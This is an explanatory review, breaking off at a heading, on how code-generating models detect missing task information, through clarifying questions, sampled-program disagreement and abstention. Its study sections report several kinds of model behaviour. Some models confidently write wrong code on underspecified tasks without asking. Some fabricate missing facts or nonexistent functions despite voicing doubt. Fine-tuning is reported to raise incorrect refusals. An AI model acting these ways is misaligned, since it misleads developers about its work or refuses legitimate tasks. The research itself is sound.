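# Can code-generating models tell when they lack the information a task needs?

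## What a model would have to report, and what a false alarm costs

A code-generating model is a language model that writes programs from a description in ordinary language. The first such systems completed single functions. Current ones mostly work as coding agents, which read a project's files, run commands, edit code and test the result, often for long stretches without supervision. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies files, tools and instructions, and sometimes lets the model ask the user questions. Researchers usually grade these models by running their programs against tests. The common measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes.

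This kind of grading assumes that the description contained what the programmer needed, but in ordinary work it may not. A user may leave out a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down, or a definition may be in a file the model never opened. *Missing context* is information that a correct solution depends on and that the model has neither received nor found. A model that proceeds without it can produce a program that runs without errors but does the wrong job. A *flag* is any signal from the model that information is missing, whether a refusal, a question, a warning or a low rating. The usefulness of flags depends on how many real gaps they catch and how often they interrupt users who had supplied enough information.

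### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks for a function that turns a piece of text into a date and, if the text is not a date, returns "the fallback value". Nothing in the request gives that value. It could be None (Python's marker for "nothing here"), an empty string, today's date or 1 January 1970, and each of these is a sensible convention in some project. Say that None is the model's best guess, with a 40% chance of being what the user meant, and that the model has a 95% chance of writing correct code for that reading. If the user will accept only the intended value, then

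P(accepted) = P(right reading) × P(correct code, given that reading) = 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

*Implementation confidence* is the model's estimate of the second factor, how likely its code is to do the task as the model understood it. *Task confidence* is the model's estimate of how likely it is to have the information needed to know what the task is. Task confidence is related to the first factor but not identical to it. Here task confidence should be close to zero because the value is missing, yet the guess is still right four times in ten.

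The 0.38 chance of acceptance is the product of a 0.40 chance that the model has guessed what the user wants and a 0.95 chance that it codes its guess correctly. Perfect coding would therefore raise the chance of acceptance only to 0.40, while one correct answer from the user would raise it to 0.95. So a model that reports 95% confidence may be right about its code and still mislead a developer, who will take the number as the chance that the program is the one they wanted.

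The same separation also appears in real failures. In one example from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous requirements, the original task guaranteed that a stack of cards always holds at least one card, and the model solved it. When the sentence with that guarantee was deleted, the model did not ask about it and wrote a program that failed. In many of the benchmark's other failures, models can likewise solve the same tasks from the full text.

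OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published guidance on how its models should behave, similarly distinguishes misunderstanding a task from making mistakes in executing it, and recommends clarifying questions mainly for misunderstandings. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of how language models decline to answer, makes the distinction more formally. It defines a(x) as the degree to which a request x can be answered, and c(x,y) as the model's confidence in a particular response y. Because a(x) depends only on the request, a model could in principle evaluate it before writing any code. Most methods in the field instead apply a cut-off to c(x,y), which Wen and colleagues note is a poor measure of answerability. Whether the two quantities can be separated inside a working model has to be tested empirically.

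The distinction matters more as models get better at coding, because the second factor approaches 1 and the result depends increasingly on the first. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, the engineer says the quality of the work now depends on how well he can clarify the unknowns, which the model otherwise fills with a best guess. This is a vendor's impression of its own product and not a measurement, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

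### Kinds of gap

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, sort defective task descriptions into three kinds. An incomplete description doesn't define what the program should do for some possible input, an ambiguous one has more than one interpretation, and a contradictory one contains conflicting statements. The date parser's description is incomplete as it stands. It would be ambiguous if it required the parser to read "03/04/2026" without specifying whether the day or the month comes first, and contradictory if it required the parser both to never raise an error and to raise one on bad input. A contradictory description also lacks information, because it doesn't specify which of the conflicting statements takes priority.

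Larbi and colleagues tested the effect of such defects on two standard collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used GPT-4 to write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each problem description. Five researchers reviewed these versions, and the team repaired those that failed. One original task asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When the description left out the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. When the description spoke of a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the function computed the area of a triangle without using the length.

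Across the experiment, defective descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20 to 40 percentage points. The models were also poor at telling clear descriptions from unclear ones, scoring between −0.1 and 0.55 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the best current systems would do. The experimenters damaged the descriptions deliberately, so they knew exactly where each gap was, but the results don't show how often real users leave such gaps.

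Many details that a task leaves open do not matter. The user of the date parser, for example, probably does not care which parsing library it uses. A task is *underspecified* in the relevant sense when its description allows several different programs and the user would accept only some of them. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) similarly notes that not all ambiguity in requirements causes confusion when a model writes the code, whether the ambiguity comes from a word, the structure of a sentence, its meaning or vagueness. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions, tests whether a question matters by generating programs under two plausible answers and checking whether they behave differently on the same inputs.

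A model should also distinguish information it can find in the project from information only the user can supply. If a configuration file contains the fallback value, or an existing test expects None, the model should read the project instead of asking the user. If the user has never decided on a value, reading won't help. OpenAI makes this distinction in the planning instructions for Codex, its coding agent. Under a revision titled *Improve plan mode prompt*, the agent should search for discoverable facts before asking about them, but ask early about preferences and trade-offs.

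The agent often cannot know in advance which sort of gap it faces. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, treat this as a problem of updating on failed searches. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

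With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30% of the time. The next search succeeds 21% of the time after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three. Each failed search makes it more likely that only a person can supply the answer. When scoring a model's questions, asking for a value that a quick search would have found should count as a false alarm, even though the request didn't include the value.

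### What a model can do about a gap

When the fallback value is missing, a model can decline to write the function, which is *abstention*. It can also ask for the value, write the function with None and say so, or use None without saying so. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" more broadly, to include hedged and partial answers, but for code it helps to separate these responses because they require different things of the user. A question needs the user's attention immediately. A stated assumption takes a little reading, and the code needs repair if the assumption was wrong. An unstated assumption requires nothing of the user until the program misbehaves.

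OpenAI's guidance generally favours stating an assumption over asking a question. The October 2025 *Model Spec* tells the model to fill gaps from context, files or searches where it can, and to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In most cases the model should then attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. In one example, a developer asks for a short Python function to be translated into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply. The approved reply assumes the code is for Node.js and says so in a comment, while asking which runtime environment the code is for counts as a violation. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to this guidance.

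The harness can push the same model toward asking questions or away from it. OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), the Codex instructions for independent execution, forbids the agent to ask the user anything when information is missing. The agent must instead make a sensible assumption, continue, and state the assumption briefly in its final message. If the user does not react to a suggestion, the agent treats it as accepted. The planning instructions, by contrast, call for many questions, although a later revision, *plan prompt*, reserves the question tool for important assumptions, facts that exploration cannot uncover, and decisions that materially change the plan. Any count of how often a model asks questions therefore partly reflects what its instructions permit.

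Researchers disagree about whether stating an assumption is enough. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for clarification by coding agents, counts "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure because the agent has invented a constraint instead of asking. It lists this alongside the "silent failure", in which the agent codes on its most likely guess without saying so. Whether stating an assumption is enough probably depends on whether anyone reads it before relying on the code. The user very likely will for a ten-line function, but that is much less certain when a long unattended run ends with a dozen assumptions in the closing message.

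A model can ask a question and still not get the information it needs. *ClarEval* also records questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which show that the agent has noticed something wrong but don't name what it needs. The benchmark's simulated user gives no specific answer to them. These questions count as flags, and they take as much of the user's attention as a good question would.

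### Counting flags

The table divides 1,000 tasks by whether they lack context and whether the model flags them. All the rates are assumed for illustration. The model flags 80% of the tasks that lack context and 10% of the tasks that have enough. The first number in each cell applies if 10% of tasks lack context, and the second applies if 2% do.

| | Context missing | Context sufficient |
|---|---|---|
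| **Flag** | Justified flag: 80 / 16 | False alarm: 90 / 98 |
| **No flag** | Missed gap: 20 / 4 | Correct silence: 810 / 882 |

*Recall* is the share of real gaps that the model flags, here 80% in both cases. The *false positive rate* is the share of sufficient tasks that it flags, here 10% in both cases. *Precision* is the share of flags that correspond to a real gap, and it is what the user experiences. At the 10% base rate it is 80 out of 170, or 47%. At the 2% base rate it is 16 out of 114, or 14%, so six interruptions in seven are needless. Precision falls even though the model is the same, because a larger share of tasks are sufficient and fewer have gaps to find.

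A model's precision on a benchmark depends on how many of the tasks have gaps. If an experimenter damages half of them, the same model will show a precision of 89%. Where only 2% of tasks have gaps, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 1.6%, without losing recall, to reach even 50% precision. Accuracy is an even worse guide, since a model that never flags anything would be right on 98% of those tasks. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which falls from 0.59 to 0.24 between the two cases in the table.

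When a model produces a graded score instead of a yes or no, someone must choose the threshold for flagging a task. A lower threshold catches more gaps but raises more false alarms. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the score over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random task with a gap gets a higher warning score than a random task without one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Because AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how many interruptions a user should expect. The flag in the table, treated as a two-level score, has an AUROC of 0.85 in both cases.

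*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. Of the claims that a model makes at 80%, four in five should be true. A score can be calibrated but useless for ranking. If a tenth of all tasks have gaps, a model that reports a 10% chance of a gap every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. A score can also rank every task with a gap above every sufficient task, yet have values that can't be read as probabilities. Calibration also depends on what the number refers to. In the date parser example, 95% is well calibrated as a claim about the code but badly wrong as a claim about acceptance.

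Training a model to flag missing information more often can move it along this trade-off without improving its judgement. Wen and colleagues cite two groups who found that fine-tuning on examples of abstention made models more conservative and increased incorrect refusals.

### When a question is worth its cost

How many false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Let g be the chance of a gap, c the cost of a question, L the cost of a wrong guess, and r the share of that loss which an answer would prevent. The share is below 1 because users sometimes answer vaguely and models sometimes misapply the answer. Suppose for simplicity that a guess across a gap is always wrong. Proceeding then costs gL on average. Asking costs c + g(1 − r)L. Asking is the cheaper course when

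g > c / (rL).

With assumed values of 5 minutes for the question, 60 minutes for the wrong guess and 0.8 for r, the threshold is 5/48, or about 10%.

Precision is the average chance that a flagged task has a gap, so it can be compared directly with this threshold. If the model asks a question about every flagged task, the 114 questions at the 2% base rate take 570 minutes and prevent 768 minutes of loss, so even flags with 14% precision save time overall. If each question took 10 minutes instead of 5, the same flags would lead to a net loss of more than six hours. Asking about every task would lose time even at the 10% base rate, where it would take 5,000 minutes to save 4,800.

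Because guesses are sometimes right, the threshold should be higher. If the model would guess correctly 40% of the time, as with the fallback value, the threshold becomes 5/(0.8 × 0.6 × 60), or about 17%. The formula also omits the cumulative effect of needless questions. A user who has dismissed a run of them may stop reading questions carefully, which would lower r for the justified ones too.

No single threshold suits every task, because c, L and r all vary. If a mistaken database migration would take ten hours to undo, the threshold falls to about 1%. For a throwaway script that takes five minutes to fix, c/(rL) is greater than 1, so the model should state an assumption rather than ask, even when it is certain that something is missing. If the user is asleep and the agent can do nothing until morning, c is mostly the time spent waiting.

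*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the general form of this rule into a method. The model lists possible user intentions with a probability for each and simulates the answers to a candidate question. It then computes how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing an answer, and asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. The paper compares this method with rules that ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which someone has to tune by hand for each task and penalty. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of these tasks involved code, and the experimenters set the stakes, for instance by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. A coding agent would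 have to estimate L from the project it is working on.

Wang and colleagues split the cost of asking into the interruption, the time to answer and the delay while the task waits, and add a cost for each search. In one of their worked cases, where each period of delay costs 1 unit, the best policy is to ask at once if the interruption costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8. They also show that an agent with other useful work left can do better by asking sooner, since the answer may arrive while it works. In another example, one extra unit of such work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75% under the lowest-cost policy. They conclude that agents should not be judged only by how rarely they ask.

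Both treatments leave the hardest step, recognizing that information is missing, to the model. Wang and colleagues' analysis assumes that every agent knows from the start that a requirement is missing, and Dong and colleagues' method uses the model's own probabilities. A model that assigns 99% probability to None as the fallback will see almost no value in asking about it, however carefully it does the rest of the calculation.

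## Disagreement among sampled programs as a warning sign

A harness can look for gaps in a task description by giving the model the same task several times and comparing the resulting programs, without asking the model how confident it is. If the model is reasonably likely to choose either None or an empty string as the date parser's fallback value, some programs will return one and some the other when run on text that isn't a date. Such disagreement suggests that the description left something open. It is less clear whether agreement suggests that the description was complete.

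### How ClarifyGPT decides when to ask

In *ClarifyGPT*, Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a working procedure for the models of the time. They assume that if a model writes programs that behave differently for the same requirement, the requirement is ambiguous and the system should ask the user what they meant.

ClarifyGPT first creates inputs on which to compare the programs. The model writes a few, and a simple routine generates more by making small random changes that suit the type of data, such as adding 1 to a number, dropping an item from a list or removing part of a string. The model then writes 25 programs for the task at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer), and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs. If the outputs are identical, it treats the requirement as clear and returns one of the programs.

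If the outputs differ, ClarifyGPT groups the programs that behave alike and picks one from each group. The model compares these programs, identifies what in the requirement could have caused the difference, and writes questions about it. For "Write a function to sort a list of elements", one group might sort in ascending order and another in descending order, so the model could ask which order the user wants. ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the end of the description, and the model writes the final program from the result.

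Comparing the programs probably helps the model ask a specific question. When Larbi and colleagues simply asked models to explain what was wrong with a defective description, almost everything the models pointed out was unclear or irrelevant.

### Results with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

In the version of the paper published in 2024, Mu and colleagues ran the procedure on 427 short Python problems from MBPP. GPT-4's programs disagreed on 140 of them, and the model wrote an average of 2.85 questions for each of those. Ten programmers answered the questions, and pass@1 over all 427 problems rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. The programmers could see the benchmark's tests while answering, so they may have known the intended outputs more precisely than an ordinary user would.

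Mu and colleagues also ran a version in which a language model answered the clarifying questions. In that version, ClarifyGPT scored 78.69%, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that asks questions about every task. ClarifyGPT did better while asking questions on only a third of the problems, although some of its advantage may come from asking better questions rather than from choosing better when to ask.

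The ten programmers also labelled each problem, judging 141 ambiguous and 286 clear. Against these labels, ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 had a precision of 88.57% and a recall of 87.94%, which works out to 124 ambiguous problems correctly flagged, 17 missed, and 16 clear problems wrongly flagged. With ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), recall was almost the same, but precision fell to 72.35%, which means it wrongly flagged 47 clear problems.

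These are good figures, but a third of the problems were ambiguous, and precision would be lower if fewer were. GPT-4's false positive rate was 5.6% (16 of 286 unambiguous problems). If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be 64% where 10% of tasks lacked needed information, and 24% where 2% did.

The procedure has practical limits too. With GPT-3.5, it cost $0.42 per hundred problems, about 25 times as much as generating one program per problem. It also needs programs that take simple inputs and return something to compare. Mu and colleagues left out 67 of the 230 Java tasks in another benchmark because models could not reliably generate the kinds of input those tasks required. The procedure would also be hard to apply to much of what coding agents now do, since a change spread across several files often has no single output to compare.

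These results come from models that are several generations old. The method depends on how much a model's sampled programs vary, which can differ between models, so the early figures can't be applied to newer models without retesting.

### When every program makes the same assumption

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) ran such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. These 2025 models are no longer the strongest available, but they are much newer than those Mu and colleagues used.

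One of their examples is MBPP task 294, which asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, one that mixes data types. The description doesn't define the maximum of a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently took it to be the largest number, whole or decimal, but the benchmark's tests show that the task's author wanted the largest whole number. For the list [3, 7.5, "apple"], Claude's programs would all return 7.5 instead of 3. ClarifyGPT's check would find a single group of programs, so the user would get the wrong function without being asked a clarifying question.

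Richter and Papadakis call it *semantic collapse* when repeated sampling on an underspecified task produces only programs that behave alike, even though the description allows several readings. The collapse is *benign* if the shared behaviour is what the user intended and *detrimental* if it is not. The test harness can't distinguish the two, because the programs' outputs match in both cases. In the experiments, a collapse counts as detrimental when all the sampled programs behave alike on the benchmark's test inputs and none of them passes the tests.

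A finite number of samples can't prove that a model would never write a different program, but it can limit how often the model would do so. Suppose the model departs from the common behaviour with probability ε. The chance that k independent programs all show the common behaviour is then (1 − ε)^k. This falls to δ or below when

k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε and δ both set at 5%, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so k is 59. If 59 programs agree, we can say with 95% confidence that the model would write a different one at most 5% of the time. Ten agreeing programs only support a limit of 26%, and 25 support a limit of 11%. If a model chooses None as the fallback value 99% of the time, all 25 of ClarifyGPT's samples will return None in 78% of trials.

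The limit applies only to the programs the model would write, which may not include the one the user wants. If Claude always counts decimals in the maximum but the user wants them excluded, a thousand samples will agree on the wrong program.

### How often models collapse

To measure this, Richter and Papadakis applied the ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory descriptions that Larbi and colleagues had made from MBPP to the 378 tasks of MBPP+, which has more thorough tests. They also used underspecified versions of HumanEval+ (164 tasks) and LiveCodeBench (182 competition problems published after the models' training data ended). They sampled up to ten programs per task unless otherwise stated.

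On average, the altered descriptions produced more disagreement. For Claude, two programs were 2.79 times as likely to give different outputs on the same input as they were on the original tasks. But all ten programs behaved alike on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect. A check like ClarifyGPT's would therefore have flagged only 27% to 50% of these tasks, even though all of them were known to have a gap.

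With 25 samples, the number ClarifyGPT used, the method would have flagged 38% to 76% of the defective problems. That is still well below the 88% recall that Mu and colleagues reported for GPT-4, but the figures are not strictly comparable because they counted ambiguities that people noticed in the original problems, while Richter and Papadakis used problems with deliberate defects. At 25 samples, Claude collapsed more often than the other two models on all three kinds of altered MBPP+ task. Three models from three companies are too few to establish a trend, but the method may well become less sensitive as models become more consistent.

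Some of these collapses did no harm, because the model had settled on the right reading. On the original descriptions, harmful collapses affected about 3% of HumanEval+ tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP+ tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Not all of these involve missing context, since a model can make the same coding mistake ten times on a clear task, especially on hard competition problems. The increase when descriptions are damaged is better evidence about gaps. On MBPP+ the rate rose to between 23% and 55%, as much as 5.5 times the original figure. On HumanEval+ it rose by a factor of up to 3.7, and on LiveCodeBench it hardly changed. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench descriptions include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for what the altered text leaves out.

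Drawing more samples reduces detrimental collapse only slowly. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP+ tasks, going from 10 samples to 25 reduced it from 11.1% to 8.5% but cost two and a half times as much. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced it from 15.1% to 11.1% at no extra cost. Richter and Papadakis estimate that bringing ε down to 1% would take about 300 programs per task. With Claude, generating that many for all 378 MBPP+ tasks would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for one program per task.

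### What the questions recover

Richter and Papadakis then simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and another language model, with access to the intended solution, as the user. If the sampled programs disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question, received an answer and tried again, until they all agreed. The table gives the results as percentages of tasks. The first two columns of figures combine the reported collapse rates for ten samples with the share of tasks that got a wrong program and no question.

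| Altered tasks | Question asked | No question, right program | No question, wrong program | Pass rate before → after questions | Pass rate with original description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 49.7 | 27.3 | 23.0 | 36.4 → 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 43.9 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 32.7 → 51.3 | 75.8 |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 42.9 | 7.4 | 49.7 | 11.2 → 13.8 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 23.8 | 65.2 | 11.0 | 71.4 → 82.9 | 84.1 |
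| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 46.7 | 21.4 | 31.9 | 25.2 → 26.4 | 28.1 |

Asking questions helped in most of these conditions. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, one round of questions raised the pass rate from 36.4% to 46.8%, and about four rounds raised it to 51.3%. On HumanEval+, questions recovered nearly all of the performance lost to the altered descriptions. But on between 11% and 49.7% of tasks, the model wrote a wrong program without asking anything, so the quality of the questions and answers made no difference there.

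Results were worst on the contradictory tasks. The model usually resolved the contradiction the same way every time, and usually wrongly. Even when it asked a question, the answer rarely led to a correct program.

Asking a question did not always lead to a correct program. At the end of the conversations, the program was still wrong on 48.7% of the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks. This includes 23.0% where the model had asked nothing and 25.7% where it had asked at least one question. Richter and Papadakis explain some of these failures by noting that the model asks about differences between its own programs. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model will ask about empty lists, and the answer won't correct the main misunderstanding. The conversation stops once the programs agree about empty lists.

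A simulated user gave the answers, and real people might give worse ones or volunteer information the model had not asked for. This affects the pass rates after questioning, but not the share of tasks on which the model never asked a question.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement

Another recent result seems much more favourable to the method. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used disagreement to detect wrong programs when there is no correct program to compare them with. They define the *incoherence* of a model on a task, I, as the chance that two of its programs give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the chance that one of its programs differs from the correct program on such an input. They prove that

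I ≤ 2E.

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, because they can't both match the correct program. In this sense, the method has no false positives. If each program has probability E of being wrong, the chance that the two disagree is at most 2E, so if the model never makes an error on a task, its programs never disagree.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and a thousand generated inputs. Of the tasks on which a model's programs made any errors, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. For GPT-4o on MBPP, disagreement revealed 40% of such tasks with two programs, 72% with ten, and 81% with fifty.

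This is compatible with what Richter and Papadakis found, because the inequality only works in one direction. A large I means E can't be small, but E can be 1 when I is zero. This happens whenever every program makes the same wrong choice, as with the mixed list. Valentin and colleagues' data contain many such cases. On the MBPP tasks where the ten programs agreed, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval it was 5%, compared with 11%.

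The two papers' rates also have different denominators. Valentin and colleagues report missing about a third of the tasks that have any errors, while Richter and Papadakis report detrimental collapse as a share of all tasks, which makes it look smaller. GPT-4.1-mini fails about 24% of the original MBPP+ tasks on a single attempt, and on 11.1% of the tasks all ten of its programs agreed but were wrong. So nearly half of the wrong programs a user would get from single attempts come from tasks where all ten samples agree.

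Disagreement is also stronger evidence than agreement when the aim is to detect missing context. Suppose the check flags 40% of tasks with gaps, in the middle of the range for newer models on altered MBPP+ tasks, and 6% of tasks without them, about the rate that Mu and colleagues found for GPT-4. These rates come from different models and tasks, so the result is only an illustration. If 10% of tasks have gaps, disagreement raises the chance of a gap from 10% to 43%. Agreement lowers it only to 6.6%, so a developer who sees ten matching programs learns very little about whether the description was complete.

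### Disagreement where nothing is missing

The guarantee of no false positives applies to errors and doesn't ensure that the questions a user has to answer are necessary. The proof assumes that each task has one correct program, which gives one correct output for every input. But the user of the date parser may only ever pass it text, and so not care whether it raises an error or returns None when given a list. Two programs that differ only on lists are then both acceptable, but the check will put them in separate groups and trigger a question.

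Generated inputs make false alarms more likely. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, the input must be a string of balanced parentheses. They have the model write the first inputs partly because it can respect a condition like this. But the routine that generates more inputs from these may remove any part of a string, so it can turn "(())" into "(()", which the task says will never occur. Two correct programs may well treat that string differently. Filtering out invalid inputs before comparing the programs, as one method for refusing difficult tasks does, removes some of these false alarms, but it can't remove disagreements about valid inputs that are unimportant to the user. CONTRA, which its designers compare with ClarifyGPT, also depends on which inputs it uses to compare programs. Richter and Papadakis note that too few test inputs will hide real differences, while overly sensitive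 comparisons will exaggerate trivial ones.

Programs can also disagree because the task is hard. If a description is complete but the model makes a different mistake each time, the disagreement correctly shows that some programs are wrong. But it is a false alarm about missing context, because the user has nothing to add. Disagreement can therefore come from low task confidence or low implementation confidence, and the outputs alone don't show which.

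Asking the user for clarification whenever sampled programs disagree can waste many questions. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4.1-mini's programs disagreed on 46.7% of the altered problems, or about 85 of the 182. But giving it the original descriptions would have raised its pass rate by only 2.9 percentage points, so most of its failures must have had a cause other than missing information, probably the difficulty of the problems. The simulated user answered questions on all 85, some over several rounds, and the model solved about two more problems than before.

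## Refusing a task the model is likely to fail

When a problem is too hard for a model, declining may be better than asking the user a question. Declining can also be useful when information is missing, because the user at least learns that something is wrong before relying on the program.

### Telling the model to say "I don't know"

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it when to do so. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) prompted code models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to write "I don't know". The prompt described a high penalty for mistakes and none for declining.

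One example is MBPP task 72, which asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder, an 8-billion-parameter model, attempted the task rather than declining it, but its function checks for a sum of two squares instead. It therefore gives the wrong answer for 3, which equals 2² − 1². The description included everything the task needed, so the model made a mistake in carrying out a clear task.

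Rathnasuriya and Yang write that all four models they studied behaved this way, but they give only this one example and no refusal rate, so we know that the instruction can fail but not how often. The models are also small, at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much weaker than the ones developers now use for serious work.

An instruction like this works only if the model can estimate reasonably well whether it will succeed. The rest of the paper suggests that these models' token probabilities (how likely they rate each piece of text as they write it) don't provide a good estimate. On MBPP+, OpenCoder's average token probability was 0.924 for programs that passed and 0.922 for programs that failed. On BigCodeBench, a harder collection of tasks that use many software libraries, CodeLlama's average was higher for failing programs than for passing ones. When its programs were ranked by average token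 probability, none in the top quarter passed.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried six measures taken before the model wrote any code. These depend only on the request, so they could in principle detect missing information. Their AUROC for predicting failure was mostly between 0.52 and 0.62, and 0.70 at best. Nobody tested them against known gaps in the descriptions, so they may be better or worse at detecting those than at predicting failure.

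Rescaling the probabilities made them better calibrated but hardly more informative. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, it reduced the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) from 0.459 to 0.248. Predicting the overall pass rate of 46% for every task would also score 0.248.

Prompting worked better in a broader test. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, most of them unrelated to code. Many of the questions lacked a necessary fact. For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers removed it by deleting everything before the final question. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when not to answer led models to abstain on more of the unanswerable questions, without a significant loss of precision.

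With the first prompt, the model must compare its confidence in an answer with a number, while with the second it must look for particular faults in the question. This may explain some of the difference in results, although the models and tasks were different too.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Recall was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models from which developers had trained them. It fell even on maths and science questions, where this training usually helps. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to be definite. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect may differ in current ones.

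### Requests that no program can satisfy

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) ran a similar test on code, giving 17 models 270 requests that no program can satisfy and 91 matched requests that a program can. According to a summary of the paper on Daniel Vaughan's blog, the impossible requests include decrypting data without the key, using software packages that don't exist, and writing a fast algorithm for a problem believed to have none. Only some of these involve missing context, such as a decryption key that the user could supply. A user who asks for a nonexistent package needs to be told that it doesn't exist.

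Across all the models, 31% of the responses to impossible requests were refusals and 54% were hallucinations, such as code that called a function nobody had written. The other 15% were neither. The two most cautious models, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, refused 60% of the time, while DeepCoder 14B refused 13% of the time. On the solvable requests, the models refused only once in 1,547 attempts.

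At these rates, about 91% of refusals would be correct even if only 2% of requests were impossible. That estimate depends on a single wrong refusal, but it suggests that these models could refuse a good deal more often before wrong refusals became a serious problem. The models named in the results are all open-weight (anyone can download them), so the strongest closed systems may behave differently.

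The blog also reports that older models acknowledged a problem with the request in 4% of their hallucinations. In newer models this rose to 43%, but they still wrote the code. The blog's figures cover 12 of the models, and its overall rates differ somewhat from those in the paper's table.

An acknowledgement like this signals a problem even though the model has not abstained, so counting only refusals understates how often newer models give a warning. A person who reads the whole reply may see the warning, but a harness that extracts the code and runs it will probably discard it. Refusal rates are also hard to compare across benchmarks, because Kirichenko and colleagues count some responses with caveats as abstentions, while Dasu, Kundu and Tan's benchmark can count code with a caveat as a hallucination.

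The wording of a request also affects how often the models hallucinate. According to the blog, they hallucinated on 51% of impossible requests phrased as questions ("How do I implement…?") and 69% of those that asked for code for internal documentation.

### How CodeRefuser predicts failure

Instead of relying on the model to decline, a harness can estimate how likely it is to fail and refuse on its behalf. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, built a system called CodeRefuser that does this. They start by defining which tasks a model should refuse. H@k is the chance that k of the model's programs, picked at random, are all wrong. If the model writes n programs and c of them are correct, then

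H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten programs, two of them correct, and k = 3, this is C(8, 3) / C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 0.47. For a single task, H@k is one minus the usual estimate of pass@k.

The model should refuse a task if H@k is above a chosen tolerance, α. Zhou and colleagues mostly used k = 3 and α = 0.2. If the model writes ten programs for a task, H@3 is 0.17 when four are correct and 0.29 when three are, so the model should attempt the task only if at least four are correct.

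On a new task there are no official tests to show which programs are correct, so CodeRefuser estimates the risk from how much the programs disagree. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases, and the harness groups the programs that behave alike, as ClarifyGPT does. CodeRefuser then uses one of two scores:

- The *cluster ratio* is the share of programs in a group. CodeRefuser refuses the task if no group's share reaches a threshold.
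- *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the programs are spread across all the groups. If pᵢ is the share in group i, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. CodeRefuser refuses the task if this is above a threshold.

If 48 of the 64 programs behave alike, the largest cluster ratio is 0.75 whatever the other 16 do. The entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.56 if those 16 all behave like each other and 1.26 if each behaves differently. The entropy score can therefore distinguish a model with one main alternative from a model with many.

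### Choosing the threshold

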